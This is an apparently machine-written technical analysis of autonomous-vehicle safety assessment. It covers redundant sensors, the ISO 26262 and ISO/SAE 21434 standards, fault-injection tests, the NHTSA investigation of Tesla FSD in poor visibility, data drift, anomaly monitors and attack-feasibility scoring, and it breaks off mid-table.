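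Redundant channels can share a cause of late detection even without a fault or bad weather. In Werling and colleagues' simulation of the blocked lane, all three channels detect objects at shorter distances when the car drives faster, mainly because the software waits for several consistent readings before it reports an object. The car also needs more room to stop at higher speed. Removing the wait would cause too many false stops, and lowering the system's maximum speed would make it available much less often. In the fleet data, the stopped vehicle was usually there because of congestion in the next lane, so the team limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it.

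Reliability engineers also have simpler models for causes they cannot name. The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed fraction β of each sensor's misses affects all the sensors at once. If each sensor misses 0.2% of encounters, these shared misses alone exceed the target unless

β < 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.002 = 1/4,000.

The team in the example test saw only three misses, so it cannot show that fewer than one miss in 4,000 is shared. Werling and colleagues call this the main difficulty with such models. For a learned perception system, it seems more useful to look for particular conditions that could make the sensors fail together, test in them, and treat any figure for β as an assumption.

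### Why ISO 26262 doesn't let BMW lower each channel's grade

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between redundant components and develop each to a lower grade. For instance, two ASIL B components can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. The components must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself.

BMW's channels fail the latter condition. The requirement is to avoid hitting the stopped vehicle, and every channel sometimes fails to detect it even when nothing is broken. Each channel therefore keeps the original requirement's full ASIL B rating. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard, because the vote already prevents a hardware or software fault in one channel from determining what the car does.

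The estimated miss rates give ISO some support, though. If a hidden software fault disables the most reliable channel, the vote succeeds only when the other two both detect the obstacle. It therefore fails in about 2/1002 + 3/1002 ≈ 0.5% of encounters, or 10,000 times the target. To meet the target, such a fault could be present in no more than one encounter in 10,000, even if nothing else ever went wrong.

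If the car detects the fault, it can let either remaining channel trigger braking on its own, which makes a miss much less likely (2/1002 × 3/1002 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶). This also causes more false stops until the driver takes over or the car completes a minimal risk manoeuvre. A self-test that detects broken channels may therefore be worth more than a slightly better sensor.

Werling and colleagues suggest replacing ISO's condition with a numerical analysis of how software faults and ordinary misses combine. This seems better than requiring each channel to be perfect, but the industry would first have to agree on what rate of software faults to assume for each ASIL, perhaps in a revised standard.

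### Breaking the sensors on purpose

A tester can introduce a fault and watch how the car responds, instead of calculating the effect. Tian and colleagues did this in a simulator with Baidu's Apollo, a driving system that fuses camera and lidar data. They tested it on motorways, city streets and intersections, with 100 scenarios for each fault.

Tian and colleagues first ran each scenario with healthy sensors and kept only those that Apollo handled safely. They then added the fault and searched for its most dangerous version, for example by varying the position and size of the dirt on a lens. The search favoured versions that brought the car closer to a collision or further from its original path. A scenario counted as a violation if more than five versions of the fault made Apollo crash, obstruct others, exceed a speed limit, run a red light, or fail to reach its destination. They repeated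 the experiment ten times and averaged the results.

| Fault | Camera: violations per 100 scenarios | Lidar: violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of line | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted out of place | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Cracked lens | 34.2 | – |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | – |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | – |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Rain, snow or mud on the unit | – | 85.8 |
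| Lost laser beams | – | 60.8 |

Apollo performed very well with a misaligned camera but very badly with a misaligned lidar. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo uses the lidar to locate obstacles and the camera mostly to help identify them, so the lidar can compensate for many camera faults but not the reverse. An assessor who gave both sensors equal credit as backups for each other would badly misjudge how well this car tolerates sensor faults.

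When a colour fault shifted the image towards red, Apollo mistook a green light for red and stopped at the intersection. When the shift was towards yellow, Apollo mistook a yellow light for green and drove through. The lidar could not correct these errors because it doesn't measure colour.

Tian and colleagues also tested pairs of faults with a common cause and found that strong light on both sensors greatly increased the number of violations. They then tried to reproduce some of the simulated failures with a real Apollo vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, turned the lidar on its mount and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. On average, 60% of these failures recurred with the lens covered, 82% with the lidar turned and 92% with the torch.

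The search looked for the worst version of each fault, and the real-vehicle tests repeated only cases that had already failed in simulation, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary driving. Random versions of the faults caused fewer violations. The results also depend on how the tester models the fault. Apollo had violations in 95.9 scenarios when Tian and colleagues turned and shifted both sensors, but in 52.5 with an older benchmark's model of misalignment.

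The tests also counted failure to reach the destination as a violation, so a car that noticed its broken lidar and parked safely would score the same as one that crashed. A risk assessment would do better to count these outcomes separately. The tests left out radar and positioning faults. They are most useful for showing which sensor the car depends on, and they could give an assessor good reason to refuse credit for the camera as a backup to Apollo's lidar.

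### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone, whereas Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system, so a person must watch the road. But Tesla is developing an unsupervised version for robotaxis, which would have no driver to compensate for a blinded camera.

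*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written Chinese summary of the debate, reports Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's argument that sensors that disagree confuse the system, and that this is riskier than using one type of sensor. It adds that Tesla fitted its own high-precision radar to some cars and then abandoned it, on the grounds that it lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio.

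When a car has only two types of sensor, no majority can settle a disagreement, such as when the camera reports a clear road and the radar reports an obstacle. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will make roughly twice as many false stops as with one sensor. Requiring both to agree will instead make it miss roughly twice as many obstacles. A third type of sensor can break the tie, and good fusion software can give the camera less weight in fog. The car can also slow down when its sensors disagree, which is often safer than relying entirely on one of them.

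Tesla's best argument for omitting lidar and radar may be the size of its fleet. Tesla stated in a public post that its cars drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. At an average of 30 mph, and with one blocked lane every 50 hours as in BMW's example, they would meet two million blocked lanes in about 15 days. BMW needs redundant sensors partly because it cannot collect that much data. Tesla perhaps can, although people drive many of those miles, and each major software change makes earlier data weaker evidence about the current system. Tesla also has to identify the vehicles its cameras failed to detect, but a camera doesn't record such a failure, and the cars have no lidar or radar to reveal it.

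The main reason to combine sensor types is that sensors of the same type can fail from the same cause. Extra cameras protect a car against a cracked lens or a blocked view, but fog, dust and low sun can impair several cameras at once. Radar and lidar work differently and measure distance directly. Fog and strong light can also impair lidar, so radar is probably the more valuable addition in those conditions. Price is becoming a weaker objection to lidar. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar now costs thousands of yuan and that Chinese manufacturers fit it to cars costing around 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

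According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by the American news site Electrek, Musk wrote privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available.

False braking, a supposed drawback of extra sensors, has also occurred in Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended its investigation of the problem in July because the agency had found little demonstrated hazard. This is mildly favorable to Tesla, but it is little evidence of how the cars would compare with the same cars fitted with radar.

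The case for several sensor types seems stronger for a driverless car. A camera-only car might still be safe enough, but its developer gets no credit for a second type of sensor and must show that the cameras alone meet the whole safety target. The car must also detect when its cameras no longer provide a usable view, early enough to stop.

### The US investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened a federal investigation into whether Tesla's cars detect poor camera visibility early enough. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. Tesla's software includes a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system missed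 common conditions such as glare or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024 that, by the company's own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also found further crashes in Tesla's records in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto reports that six additional crashes are under review. The true number could be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying all such crashes consistently. This also weakens the argument from fleet size, since a company that cannot reliably find its crashes will struggle even more to find missed detections that harmed nobody.

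In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. When NHTSA published its findings, it did not know when Tesla had installed this or in which cars. 试驾备忘录 reports that a version of FSD released in November 2026 changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and typically precedes a recall. It will assess whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

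In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The title is suggestive, but it is weak evidence without the contents. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks about changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

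The nine crashes show that a camera system can lose its view of the road and fail to detect the loss in time. A driver supervising the car might notice, but a driverless car with the same weakness would keep going. The crashes don't show that camera-only cars crash more often than cars with radar or lidar, because NHTSA has not published a comparable rate for those cars.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. On 5 December 2026, 试驾备忘录 described the investigation as still under way.

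## Data drift and the credit given to anomaly detection

A driving system can also get worse while every sensor works perfectly, because the roads no longer resemble the data its networks were trained on. This change in conditions or inputs after training is called data drift. Developers look for drift in the data the fleet sends back and retrain the networks over weeks or months, but the car itself has to respond within seconds. It can use anomaly detection, which checks for inputs or outputs unlike those in its training and tests, and then slow down or stop. Assessors have to decide how much credit to give this check.

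### Four kinds of drift

BMW's injury-rate formula multiplies how often a situation occurs by the probabilities of dangerous behaviour, collision and injury. Each kind of drift makes a different part of the estimate wrong.

| What changes | Driving example | What becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The fleet moves to a snowy city, or a new camera model produces darker images at dusk | The chance of dangerous behaviour, which the developer measured on the old images |
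| Frequencies of known situations | A long programme of roadworks doubles the number of partly blocked lanes | The situation rate |
| Rules or meanings | A city starts to let cyclists ride through red lights after giving way | The definition of correct behaviour, and therefore the old test results |
| Objects | Delivery robots appear on pedestrian crossings for the first time | The list of hazardous events, which has no entry for them |

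If roadworks raise the rate of blocked lanes from 0.02 to 0.04 per hour, the network performs as well as before but the car causes twice as many deaths. To stay within BMW's illustrative budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the network could then fail in at most one encounter in four million, instead of one in two million.

Frequencies can also shift within a situation. In the earlier example where half of the blocked lanes were in faster traffic, the car failed more often there and its crashes were deadlier, and the total came to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. If faster traffic accounts for 80% of encounters, the total becomes

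0.02 × (0.2 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.02 + 0.8 × 9 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.18) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁹,

even though the car meets no more blocked lanes than before.

The remedies differ too. More images from the snowy city will probably help the network there. When a rule changes, adding more of the old data makes the network worse, because its labels follow the old rule. For a new kind of object, the team has to go back to the search for hazards.

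### Measuring drift when correct labels arrive late or never

The direct way to measure a miss rate is to have people mark every pedestrian in a random sample of the fleet's recordings. This is slow, and the sample has to be large. If the miss rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, a sample of 1,000 encounters will contain about four misses instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 40 instead of 20, which is unlikely to be chance.

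*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore recommends watching proxy signals that are available during driving, and using late or selected labels to measure true performance afterwards. One common proxy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fleet's current mix of conditions (shares p) has moved from the mix in the training data (shares q):

D = Σ p ln(p/q).

Suppose the training data were 80% daylight, 15% dusk and 5% night, and the fleet now does 60%, 15% and 25% of its driving in those conditions. Then D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0 + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ 0.23. D would be zero if the proportions had not changed.

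D does not measure whether the car drives worse. If the share of fog, rather than night, had risen from 5% to 25% and the share of clear weather had fallen to match, D would still be 0.23. But Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, found that object detectors trained on clear days lost at most 3% of their accuracy in fog and at least 50% at night.

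Proxies based on the network's outputs are more directly related to the danger, but they are ambiguous. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) states that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". If the fleet detects 30% fewer pedestrians per kilometre, there may be fewer pedestrians, or the network may be missing more of them.

Later data can sometimes supply the missing label. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, the developer can check the recording and find that the person was in view from 50 metres. This method reveals late detections, but not pedestrians the car never detected.

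In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use another label that needs no human annotation. The network predicts where the car will be a moment later, and the car then measures where it actually is. A growing gap between the two suggests that the network no longer fits its surroundings. They tested this on recorded drives, where a human was steering. The signal is probably weaker when the network is driving, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will plan to drive straight on and then do so, and its position will still match the prediction.

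Fang and colleagues go further and use the gap, together with the network's uncertainty, to adjust the network during the drive. Under severe image corruption, this on average recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the rise in collisions. It also creates a problem for the assessor, because the adjusted network is no longer exactly the one that passed the tests.

The developer also has to decide when a signal is strong enough to act on. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that recommends retraining only when three separate drift detectors agree. After a software update to a parking service, the system took about ten minutes to raise the alarm. That delay hardly matters for retraining, but it is far too long to protect a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment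 for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025), which concerns radio networks, weighs the expected benefit of retraining against the drawbacks of an unnecessary update. A vehicle developer could use the same rule and count repeating the safety tests among the drawbacks.

### How much weather, darkness and new places degrade perception

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on about 12,400 clear daytime images and tested them, without adjustment, on images from a second data set. The table shows how much accuracy the detectors lost relative to clear weather, as a range across the five. The accuracy score combines missed and false detections.

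| Condition | Average of four classes | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 16–24% | under 1% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Night | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

The night averages are worse than the figures for cars and people because detection of buses and trucks fell sharply, and all four classes count equally. But the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so the figures for people are better evidence. The two data sets also differ in more than weather. Most of the detectors were more accurate at finding buses in fog than on clear days, and fog is unlikely to explain that improvement.

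Broad weather labels can mislead in other ways. Taylor and colleagues set a single confidence threshold for a different collection of bad-weather images, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects, but it missed 25% in fog, the condition that had seemed harmless to Mahin and colleagues. For lidar, *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) found that detection improved as snowfall grew heavier. Falling snow added noise, but vehicles also returned more laser points, perhaps because of snow lying on them. A developer who tracks only "hours in snow" could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

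Planners can also do badly in a new city. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), one planner's paths in Singapore were on average 8.64 metres to the side of the recorded paths. Fine-tuning on three other cities reduced this to 5.60 metres, even though traffic in those cities keeps to the other side of the road. The remaining error is still more than the width of a lane.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models on new objects and situations, using 100 pairs of simulated routes. The two routes in each pair were identical except for one unfamiliar element, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. Across seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes. It fell by only 1.8% for a rule-based program with perfect information about the scene, so the routes were still drivable.

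One learned planner's success rate fell by 31.8% even though it received the exact position of every object. Perception errors could not have caused the drop, so a monitor that checks only perception would have had no fault to detect.

### Ways of detecting an anomaly

The simplest anomaly detectors use the network's uncertainty. If the network gives a probability q that an object is present, the entropy of that prediction is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.06 at q = 0.99. High entropy across a scene suggests that the network is performing poorly on it.

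A network can be confidently wrong, and it outputs no confidence score for an object it never detects. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, the detector with the best clear-weather accuracy found 55% of people on clear days and 36% at night. In both conditions, the confidence of its detections matched how often they were correct to within about 2 percentage points, so a monitor of that confidence would have been unlikely to raise an alarm.

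Other detectors measure distance from the training data. They summarise each scene as a list of numbers from inside the network, learn where the training scenes cluster, and flag scenes far from any cluster. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on an end-to-end planner. It counted a failure when the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's or collided where the human's did not. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random failure gets a higher alarm score than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Distance from the training data scored 0.50 to 0.53, perhaps because an unfamiliar scene can be easier to drive through than a familiar junction. It scored up to 0.73 for a network that draws lane maps.

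Advani and colleagues did much better with a small network trained on examples of past failures. It scored 0.90 using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, and adding the planner's internal numbers did not measurably improve the score. If the car flagged the riskiest fifth of scenes, the failure rate would fall from 31.4% across all scenes to 17.1% in the rest, and the network would catch about 57% of failures. It was weaker on physical danger, scoring 0.70 for plans that passed within a metre of another road user.

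*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also uses a monitor that learns when perception is unreliable, but expresses the result as readable rules. An engineer can therefore spot an unreasonable rule, although the monitor still misclassifies some conditions.

A car can also compare several channels and treat disagreement as a warning. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five detectors on the same camera images as a car approached a stop sign. Fog, low light and partly hidden signs often made the detectors disagree in simulation, and delayed confident detection until the car was too close to stop comfortably. But in a real drive at 25 mph, when a person partly hid the sign, all five agreed that there was no sign. The car needed 19 metres to stop, but the detectors' average confidence passed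 the required level only about 13 metres from the sign. All five were trained on the same public image dataset, which may be one reason they failed together.

Finally, the car can check whether its perception is physically plausible. In another real drive, at 10 mph, the average confidence in the stop sign fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, and recovered by 7 metres. Stop signs don't vanish and return, so a simple rule could flag this and keep the sign in the car's description of the scene. The rule would not have helped at 25 mph, because the sign didn't appear in the output until too late.

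### The Connected Dependability Cage, from monitor to fallback

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, combine several of these checks. Their design works as follows:

1. Several different networks, for example one for the camera and one for the lidar, each produce a list of objects.
2. A "Safe Zone" around the car, calculated from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, removes objects that pose no immediate danger.
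3. The Function Monitor compares the remaining objects by class, distance and size. The allowed differences come from the hazard analysis.
4. If a network's output differs too much from the others, a voter leaves it out before the lists are fused.
5. Meanwhile, the Anomaly Monitor checks the raw sensor data for scenes unlike the training data, using networks trained to recognise what is normal.
6. If it finds an anomaly, the car switches to a fallback without machine learning. This groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.
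7. The car continues with restrictions or makes an emergency stop. A remote operator can step in when the car cannot resolve the problem itself.
8. Each alarm also saves the sensor data, which developers use to retrain the networks.

Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scene, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network did not classify it as a vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

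In the other scene, a person lay in the road. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped and saved the data. After retraining, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

These tests show that the monitors can work on a real car, but two staged scenes are too few to estimate a detection rate or false alarm rate. The retrained network was also tested on the kind of scene it had just been trained on, so it might still miss a person lying in a different position. The tests also did not cover the automatic switch to the fallback in step 6. With only two networks, the voter in step 4 has no majority to follow, which may be why the car stopped.

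The fallback could also share a weakness with the networks it replaces. A person lying down may not fit the cylinder that represents a pedestrian, so the fallback might misclassify the person who triggered the switch to it. On this evidence, an assessor could not give the design any numerical credit, though it would be sensible to test it further.

### Monitors that ignore harmless errors

Perception errors are common, and most are harmless. For example, a car doesn't need to stop because it failed to detect a vehicle parked in a side street. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer et al., 2023) presents a monitor that reacts only when an error makes the planned path unsafe.

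Suppose the radar detects a vehicle that the camera misses, and the fused output leaves it out. A separate fault detector notices the conflict, and the monitor constructs an alternative scene that includes the vehicle. It then predicts many possible futures for both scenes, assuming that the car follows its plan, and gives each future a danger score. If A is the score in the scene as the car perceived it and B the score in the alternative, the monitor estimates

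R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

the chance that the alternative is dangerous when the perceived scene seems safe. The threshold θ adapts to the scene. In the best-performing version, 99% of futures in the perceived scene score below it.

If the missed vehicle is in the car's path, perhaps only 5% of the alternative futures score below θ. Then R is at least 1 − 0.05/0.99 ≈ 0.95, however the two scores are correlated. That exceeds the alarm level of 0.9, so the car should act. If the vehicle is in a side street, 98% of the alternative futures might score below θ. The guaranteed minimum for R is then only about 0.01, and the monitor stays silent. (The real monitor also allows for sampling error.)

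Antonante and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 simulated perception failures, of which 24 led to a collision. It caught 22 of these and raised five false alarms in the other 76 cases. A more conservative monitor, which assumes that other road users may try to hit the car, caught 23 but raised about 71 false alarms. Ignoring harmless errors therefore missed one more collision but avoided most of the unnecessary stops.

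The results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in a real car. The experiment assumed that the fault detector had already found the error, and the alternative scene was the true one with a little noise added. In a real car, the monitor would have to reconstruct the missing vehicle from imperfect sensor data, and it could not do so if every sensor had missed the vehicle.

### Calculating the credit

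For example, if a monitor catches 90% of dangerous cases and the fallback prevents harm in 95% of those, they avert 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the harm, and 14.5% of the risk remains.

This reduction is useful, but it cannot make a weak design safe enough. For the three-sensor vote, it would lower the estimated failure probability from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still about three times BMW's target of 5 × 10⁻⁷. In this example, better detection would help more than a better fallback, because raising detection to 99% would leave 6% of the original risk, while a perfect fallback would leave 10%.

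A 95% success rate for the fallback may be optimistic. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a safeguard that corrects perception during driving, using the range of true positions that earlier data had linked to each perception output. A simulated car drove safely in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception but failed in 45 with learned perception. The correction prevented 33 of those failures, or 73%. In the other 12, the true position lay outside the expected range. If a fallback succeeded only 73% of the time, the same monitor would leave 34% of the risk.

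Drift can also reduce the credit without any change to the monitor. Suppose 80% of dangerous cases occur in ordinary light, where the monitor catches 97.5%, and 20% in low sun, where it catches only 60%. Overall, it catches 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 90%. If the fleet moves to a place where low sun accounts for 60% of dangerous cases, the overall rate falls to 75%, and the remaining risk roughly doubles, from 14.5% to 29%. The assessor should therefore calculate the credit separately for each important condition.

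### The cost of false alarms

Now suppose, again as an illustration, that one scene in 10,000 is anomalous. A detector flags 95% of anomalous scenes and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. In 10,000 scenes, it will raise on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. An alarm is therefore correct with probability

0.95 / (0.95 + 500) ≈ 0.0019,

or about one time in 530. If the car checks one scene per second, it will have about 180 false alarms an hour.

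The car clearly cannot stop for all of these. Suppose one unnecessary emergency stop in 10,000 causes a severe injury, and the team allots such stops a tenth of BMW's illustrative limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe-or-worse injuries per hour. The car may then make at most

7.5 × 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁴ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵

unnecessary stops per hour, or one in about 13,000 hours. This is more than two million times fewer than the detector's false alarms.

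Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms. If both have the rates above and err independently, false alarms fall to nine an hour and about one alarm in 29 is correct, but the pair catches 90% of anomalies instead of 95%. Waiting for an alarm to persist over several scenes also removes some false ones, but it uses time that the car may need for braking.

False alarms do less harm when the response is milder, so far more of them are acceptable if the car slows slightly than if it stops in its lane. But slowing prevents less harm when an alarm is correct, so the team has to estimate a separate success rate for each response and add the risk that the response itself creates.

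Lowering the main network's confidence threshold, so that it also reports less certain detections, has a similar drawback. Taylor and colleagues found that a threshold set to miss 20% of objects on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Reducing the night-time miss rate to 20% meant accepting between 43 and 117 false detections per image. A threshold that acceptably balances missed objects against false detections in one condition can therefore be unusable in another.

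### What evidence would justify the credit

The developer should first test the monitor on anomalies that nobody used to design or tune it. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, the monitor would have to catch all of 29 independent test cases, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. To show that it catches at least 99%, it would have to catch all of about 300. Thirty variations on a person lying in the road would count as little more than one case. Antonante and colleagues' result of 22 out of 24 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73%, even before allowing for the simplified conditions of their test.

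An alarm should also count as a success only if it comes early enough to act on. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary object needs 23 metres to stop on a dry road, so the alarm must come at least 1.7 seconds before the collision. On the slippery road from the first example, with half the braking, the alarm must come at least 2.8 seconds before. The monitor of Antonante and colleagues gave an average warning of 4.7 seconds, but the median was 3.0 seconds, so some warnings may have been too late for a slippery road.

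The hardest thing to show is that the monitor doesn't fail together with the main network. The credit depends on the cases that the network gets wrong, so the tester should collect those cases and measure how many the monitor catches, rather than rely on a high detection rate over all anomalies. As with the redundant sensor channels, a shared camera or shared training data makes joint failures more likely.

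Current monitors can fail this test even when the car has a second type of sensor. Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked a simulated road with a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road. The four strongest models had driven the matching ordinary routes almost perfectly, but all failed completely at the wall. One had lidar, which should have revealed a solid surface. In another scene, the same model detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. A check on its perception would have found no error in that scene, so the monitor also has to compare the planned path with the detected objects.

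Passing all these tests shows only that a monitor can handle accidental anomalies. An attacker can search for an input that makes the network err without triggering the monitor.

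## Scoring deliberate interference

BMW's injury-rate formula begins with how often a situation occurs, which a developer can estimate from traffic data. An attacker can create the situation, so its past frequency doesn't reliably predict how often it will occur. In the earlier example of three voting sensors, low sun on a wet road occurred in 1% of encounters and made the vote fail in 2.8% of those, or 0.028% of all encounters. An attacker who waits for a sunny evening after rain raises that 0.028% to 2.8%, a hundredfold increase, before doing anything to the sensors.

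The attacker can also choose where to attack. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), a study of attacks on lidar-based positioning, assumes a target with a fixed route, such as an autonomous bus. The attacker can learn the route in advance and identify the type of lidar from its appearance.

Years without an attack are also weak evidence that attacks will stay rare. If a fleet drives 100 million hours without one, the calculation used earlier for unlisted hazards gives an upper bound of about 3 attacks per 100 million hours. But this assumes a steady rate, and a single published attack method could raise the rate within days, since it might work on every car with the same software. Assessors therefore rate attack feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out the attack, instead of using its frequency.

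### From asset to treatment

ISO/SAE 21434 calls its procedure threat analysis and risk assessment. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe its activities. Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stopped vehicle that makes a self-driving car's network see an empty road. The assessment might run as follows:

1. **Identify the asset.** This is the perception output, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with it.
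2. **Describe the damage scenario.** The car hits the stopped vehicle. The description leaves out how the attacker caused this.
3. **Rate the impact.** Assessors consider safety, financial, operational and privacy harm, and rate each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A potentially fatal crash is severe.
4. **Describe the threat scenario.** Someone causes the perception output to omit the vehicle.
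5. **List the attack paths.** The sticker is one path, and breaking into the car's internal network may be another.
6. **Rate the feasibility** of each path as very low, low, medium or high. If several paths lead to the same threat, the assessor can use the highest rating.
7. **Determine the risk value**, from 1 to 5, by combining impact and feasibility.
8. **Choose a treatment.** The developer can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it.

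In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists three combinations with a value of 3: moderate impact with high feasibility, major with medium, and severe with low. An easy attack that does moderate harm can therefore get the same risk value as a difficult one that could kill someone.

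### Turning the attacker's effort into points

The standard doesn't prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but it gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a lower total means an easier attack.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
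| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The knowledge factor can make an attack look harder than it is. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two attackers who feed false sensor readings to a simulated lane-keeping system. An attacker who relies on confidential design data scores 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 21, which is low feasibility. One who only records the vehicle's normal network traffic scores 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8, which is high. Both pushed the simulated vehicle about 1.25 metres off course. An assessor who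 considered only the first attacker would count the secrecy of the design data as protection, even though the second attacker doesn't need that data.

The time factor alone can move the rating from low to high. Suppose an expert needs six months to design the sticker, uses public information, can easily reach the parked vehicle and prints the sticker on an ordinary printer. The total is 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24, which is low feasibility. If the same work takes one month, the total is 11, which is high. Once someone publishes the design, a layperson may be able to copy it in a day, for a total of 1. With severe impact, publication could raise the risk value from 3 to 5 without any change to the car.

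Breier and Hou recommend rating the person who copies a known attack, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. This seems right for stickers too, unless each car or place needs a new design.

The standard's other two examples rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low, however weak the vehicle's protection. Even when the impact is severe, the risk value is then only 2. The points method has the opposite problem, because its result depends heavily on the assumed attacker. Breier and Hou show that one electromagnetic attack on a vehicle's computer can total 27, 21, 15 or 11 points, so it can receive any of the four ratings.

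It is unclear how "physical access" applies to a sticker, since the attacker never touches the self-driving car. Breier and Hou leave out sensor spoofing because it needs its own interpretation of feasibility. Schröder and Breier (2024) conclude in *RMF* that no single number can represent the effort of attacking a learned model in a vehicle. They use four values, which the assessor has to interpret individually.

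### What limits each kind of attacker

The factors that matter most depend on the type of interference. The table shows the main difference for scoring purposes.

| Interference | Example | What the attacker needs most | Vehicles at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
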